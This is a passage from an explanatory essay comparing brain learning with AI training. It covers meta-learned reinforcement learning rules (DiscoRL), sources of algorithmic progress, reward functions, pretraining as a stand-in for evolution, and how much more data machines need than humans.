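2. A second network, the meta-network, looks at an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent should reduce. At first it is random, so the agents learn nothing useful.
3. After the agents have learned for a while, the program measures how well they play and calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them play better.
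4. It makes that change and repeats the process.

This resembles evolution, with the meta-network as the genome and each agent's training as a lifetime. The rule discovered on 57 Atari games, Disco57, also worked on two collections of games that were not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, came from training on all three collections. The discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several difficult tests. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards. The rules also improved as the researchers added more varied games, and steady progress of this kind makes a search practical.

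However, the search required a lot of play. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a small scale, estimates that discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. If each step covers four frames at 60 frames a second, as is usual for Atari, that is about 72 years of continuous play. It is hard to say how much more play harder problems would need, because researchers had made very few comparisons between methods of this kind, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*. One harder problem is learning alongside other agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which tests Disco103 in cooperative games, points out that every update to one agent changes what its teammate experiences and learns.

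DiscoRL also discovered less than a genome has to specify. People chose the agents' architecture, the games supplied the rewards, and the agents still used backpropagation to reduce the loss. DiscoRL discovered what the agents should predict and how they should learn from those predictions, but not how a synapse in the brain gets its error signal.

### Architecture and scale

If the genome's main contribution is a good architecture, progress should come from trying many designs and making the best ones larger. The history of AI fits this fairly well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) start from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain when they tested them in small networks. They estimate that other known innovations also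 contributed less than tenfold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress to innovations whose advantage grows with compute.

Such innovations are hard to recognise in small experiments. Suppose a new architecture is only as efficient as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. At ten billion times the compute of the test, it would be 32 times as efficient as the old one. A group with one graphics card would probably discard it. This favours companies with large data centres and makes gradual progress more likely.

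Byrnes answers that LLMs improve this way because they depend heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't improve that way. But the brain also seems to have benefited from scale, since the human cortex is much larger than a chimpanzee's.

### A list of rewards

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while the signals that drive learning remain underexplored. If the brain relies on many specific loss functions, as he suggested to Patel, the missing part of AI would be a list of those functions. Each might be short, but nobody knows what most of them are.

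Researchers could find some of these items, such as curiosity, by trial and error, because they improve performance. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games. These include *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are so rare that earlier programs made almost no progress.

Other items on the list would not show up in a test of ability. A program that doesn't care about its friends' feelings may write code as well as one that does, so a search for better performance would find curiosity but not compassion. The list therefore probably matters more for what an AI wants than for what it can do. Byrnes seems to agree, since he studies reward functions mainly to make future AI safe and attributes most of the difference in ability to an undiscovered way of learning. In his theory, a brain-like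 AI would need something like thought assessors to care about people at all.

Researchers also disagree about how much human thinking depends on rewards. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi reports that Karpathy believes animals use reinforcement learning for motor skills and similar tasks but not for intelligence. Zvi disagrees because he finds that he predicts people, including himself, better if he assumes that rewards shape their thinking too.

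Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasises the value function, which estimates whether an intermediate step is good or bad before the final result is known. A programmer who feels uneasy about an approach may drop it after ten minutes, whereas a learner without a value function would have to finish the program, see it fail and work out why. Calcalist reports that Sutskever thinks emotions shape this function in people and help them learn from little experience. The genome can't contain a programmer's judgement about code, so people must learn most of their value function, starting from inherited rewards. If Sutskever is right, machine search may help, since a 2020 program by Oh, Hessel and colleagues found its own alternative to value functions.

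### Timing, and a substitute for evolution

Developmental timing would be the easiest ingredient to copy. A laboratory can change the order of its training material, or start with blurred images, without inventing anything. But researchers have already tried many such curricula and mostly found small gains, so a huge undiscovered benefit seems unlikely.

Training a network before it receives real data, as retinal waves do, has given somewhat better results. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on artificial patterns. Each pattern was a grid whose cells changed according to a randomly chosen rule, so the model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. After training on 160 million tokens of these patterns (a token is a piece of data roughly the size of a short word), the model learned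 from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

Rich inherited wiring would be the hardest ingredient to copy. If Zador is right that animals owe most of their abilities to it, a newborn benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and AI developers need some substitute for evolution. Karpathy, who made the argument about the newborn zebra, thinks they have found one in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an LLM learns to predict text from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts" instead of animals, because these systems learn by imitating people.

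Pretraining must be replacing more than evolution, though. The bases under selection in the human genome hold at most 664 million bits, while 40 trillion tokens of text hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 240,000 times as much. Most of what an LLM learns from text is what people learn from childhood, school and culture.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is a weak guide to AI training for a related reason. Evolution can adjust an animal's learning process and rewards, but nearly everything the animal learns is lost when it dies. In his account, human abilities grew suddenly because culture began to preserve that knowledge across generations. AI training changes a network's weights directly, and developers can pass on what one system has learned to the next, so AI development has no similar loss to fix. If he is right, the short time between chimpanzees and humans is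 weaker evidence for Byrnes's simple core than it seems, because culture could explain much of the jump.

### What AI does without the brain's drives or stages

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are uneven. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its overall index and in mathematics, but not in software engineering. These systems have no hunger, need for company or critical periods, so advanced mathematics and programming evidently don't require them.

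This doesn't show that a learner could do without them if it had no human text. People with drives and childhoods wrote the text, so an LLM can imitate the results of curiosity without having been curious. Byrnes stresses the importance of imitation in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks this mostly improves a model's choice among steps it already knows. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If further training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, even though it already knew every step before that training.

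Byrnes warns that several of the studies behind this view used older, weaker models, and one study claims that enough reinforcement learning does produce new kinds of solution. Even if he is right, his example shows that an AI can solve previously unsolved problems by combining known steps more reliably.

Some of his claims from 2025 have not held up well. He expected LLMs to remain a research tool, like a search engine, and not to become autonomous researchers. The recent proofs contradict this. *Expenditure horizon* (2026) also mentions many reports of AI contributing to problems in AI research itself, sometimes autonomously, though it cautions that successes are more likely to be reported and that the contributions are hard to compare with human effort.

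Byrnes himself had used the Riemann hypothesis to answer critics who said that someone would already have found a simple core of intelligence if it existed. He replied that the hypothesis had also resisted mathematicians for a long time and might still have an elegant proof. He was right that a discovery can take a long time. But an AI made that discovery, so AI could also find the core, if there is one. Byrnes had rejected the idea that LLM agents would discover the next kind of AI.

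He also predicted that LLMs would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. This is hard to test quickly, because even a capable system would probably need years to do it. In 2026 he still maintained that LLMs lack a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods. This could be true, but he admitted that he finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions, so for now it is of little use for forecasting.

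Other forecasts from late 2025 are also unresolved. Karpathy told Patel that human-level AI was about a decade away. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever predicted that making models another hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do, and that 2026 would begin a new age of research. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models were a new way of training and using AI, so the acceleration fits Sutskever's emphasis on research at least as well as it fits a forecast based on size alone. In mid-2026, Marblestone's observation that AI systems don't keep learning after training still seemed broadly true.

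### How much more data do machines need?

AI can therefore reach expert level in some fields without the brain's inherited ingredients, but it usually needs far more experience than a person does:

| Skill | Human experience | Machine experience |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 100 million words by age 12 | 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open models |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Less than a year to become competitive | 18 years of recorded human games, then 13,300 years of self-play |
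| Driving | A few dozen hours of practice | About 200 million miles for Waymo |
| Atari games | About two hours each | About two hours each, with better than human scores on 15 of 26 games |

The language figures differ by a factor of 150,000 to 400,000, if each token counts as a word. The Atari result shows that such gaps can shrink. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that exceeded the human average with two hours of play, partly because it used larger networks. The result in the table comes from EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. It still fails badly when rewards are rare. In *Private Eye*, it scores 100 points, while people score about 70,000.

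Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count too. AlphaZero learned from 40 million games against itself, and he thinks this number would still matter if most of those games had taken place inside a learned model. He is right if the goal is to compare learning algorithms. For training a robot, the hours of real experience matter more, because imagined practice requires only compute.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because the person has already spent years learning about the world. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked familiar. People took over 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the original. Nobody inherits the concept of a key that opens a door, so much of this advantage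 comes from earlier learning rather than the genome.

Children also learn from much more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second. Over 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, a 12-year-old receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. But Byrnes points out that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. He recalls that vision provides more than 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind child gets less than a sixth of the information in the corpus. The essay suggests that the other senses may supply as much as vision does, which would give the blind child 15 times the corpus. These two estimates differ by a factor of about 100, so nobody can yet say how large the gap between the child's data and the machine's is when all the senses are counted.

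The brain's size is another possible explanation. It has about 150 trillion synapses, while rumours put one of the largest AI models at 10 trillion parameters. Larger networks learn more from the same data, and a widely used formula for language models describes how much:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants, and β is about 0.366. Suppose the size term and the data term are equal. Making the network infinitely large would remove the size term, so the data term could double without increasing the error, and the network would need 2^(1/0.366), or about 6.6, times less data. Enlarging a network that is too small for its training data could save more data, which may matter for the computers in cars. But if the formula holds for anything like a brain,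 size explains only a small part of a 150,000-fold gap in the number of words.

An inherited learning rule, architecture or set of rewards could matter most in the remaining gap. Byrnes says that no known general algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay agrees that some ideas are missing but predicts that they will resemble existing ones, and it gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours.

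Byrnes also thinks the brain's method would save both data and compute, whereas the essay predicts that most further savings of data will require more compute, for planning, replaying old experience and generating artificial examples. If so, matching human data efficiency would make AI more expensive to train, and a small group with a few chips would be unlikely to get there first.

Poor data efficiency may not hold back AI much in fields with plenty of text or cheap practice, because a company can train a model once and run many copies, whereas each person has to learn separately. If a model trains on 40 trillion tokens and a million copies run at the same time, that is 40 million tokens per copy, less than the 100 million words a child hears by age 12. Poor data efficiency matters more where each job requires learning something new from a few expensive attempts, because a company can't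 collect that experience in advance.
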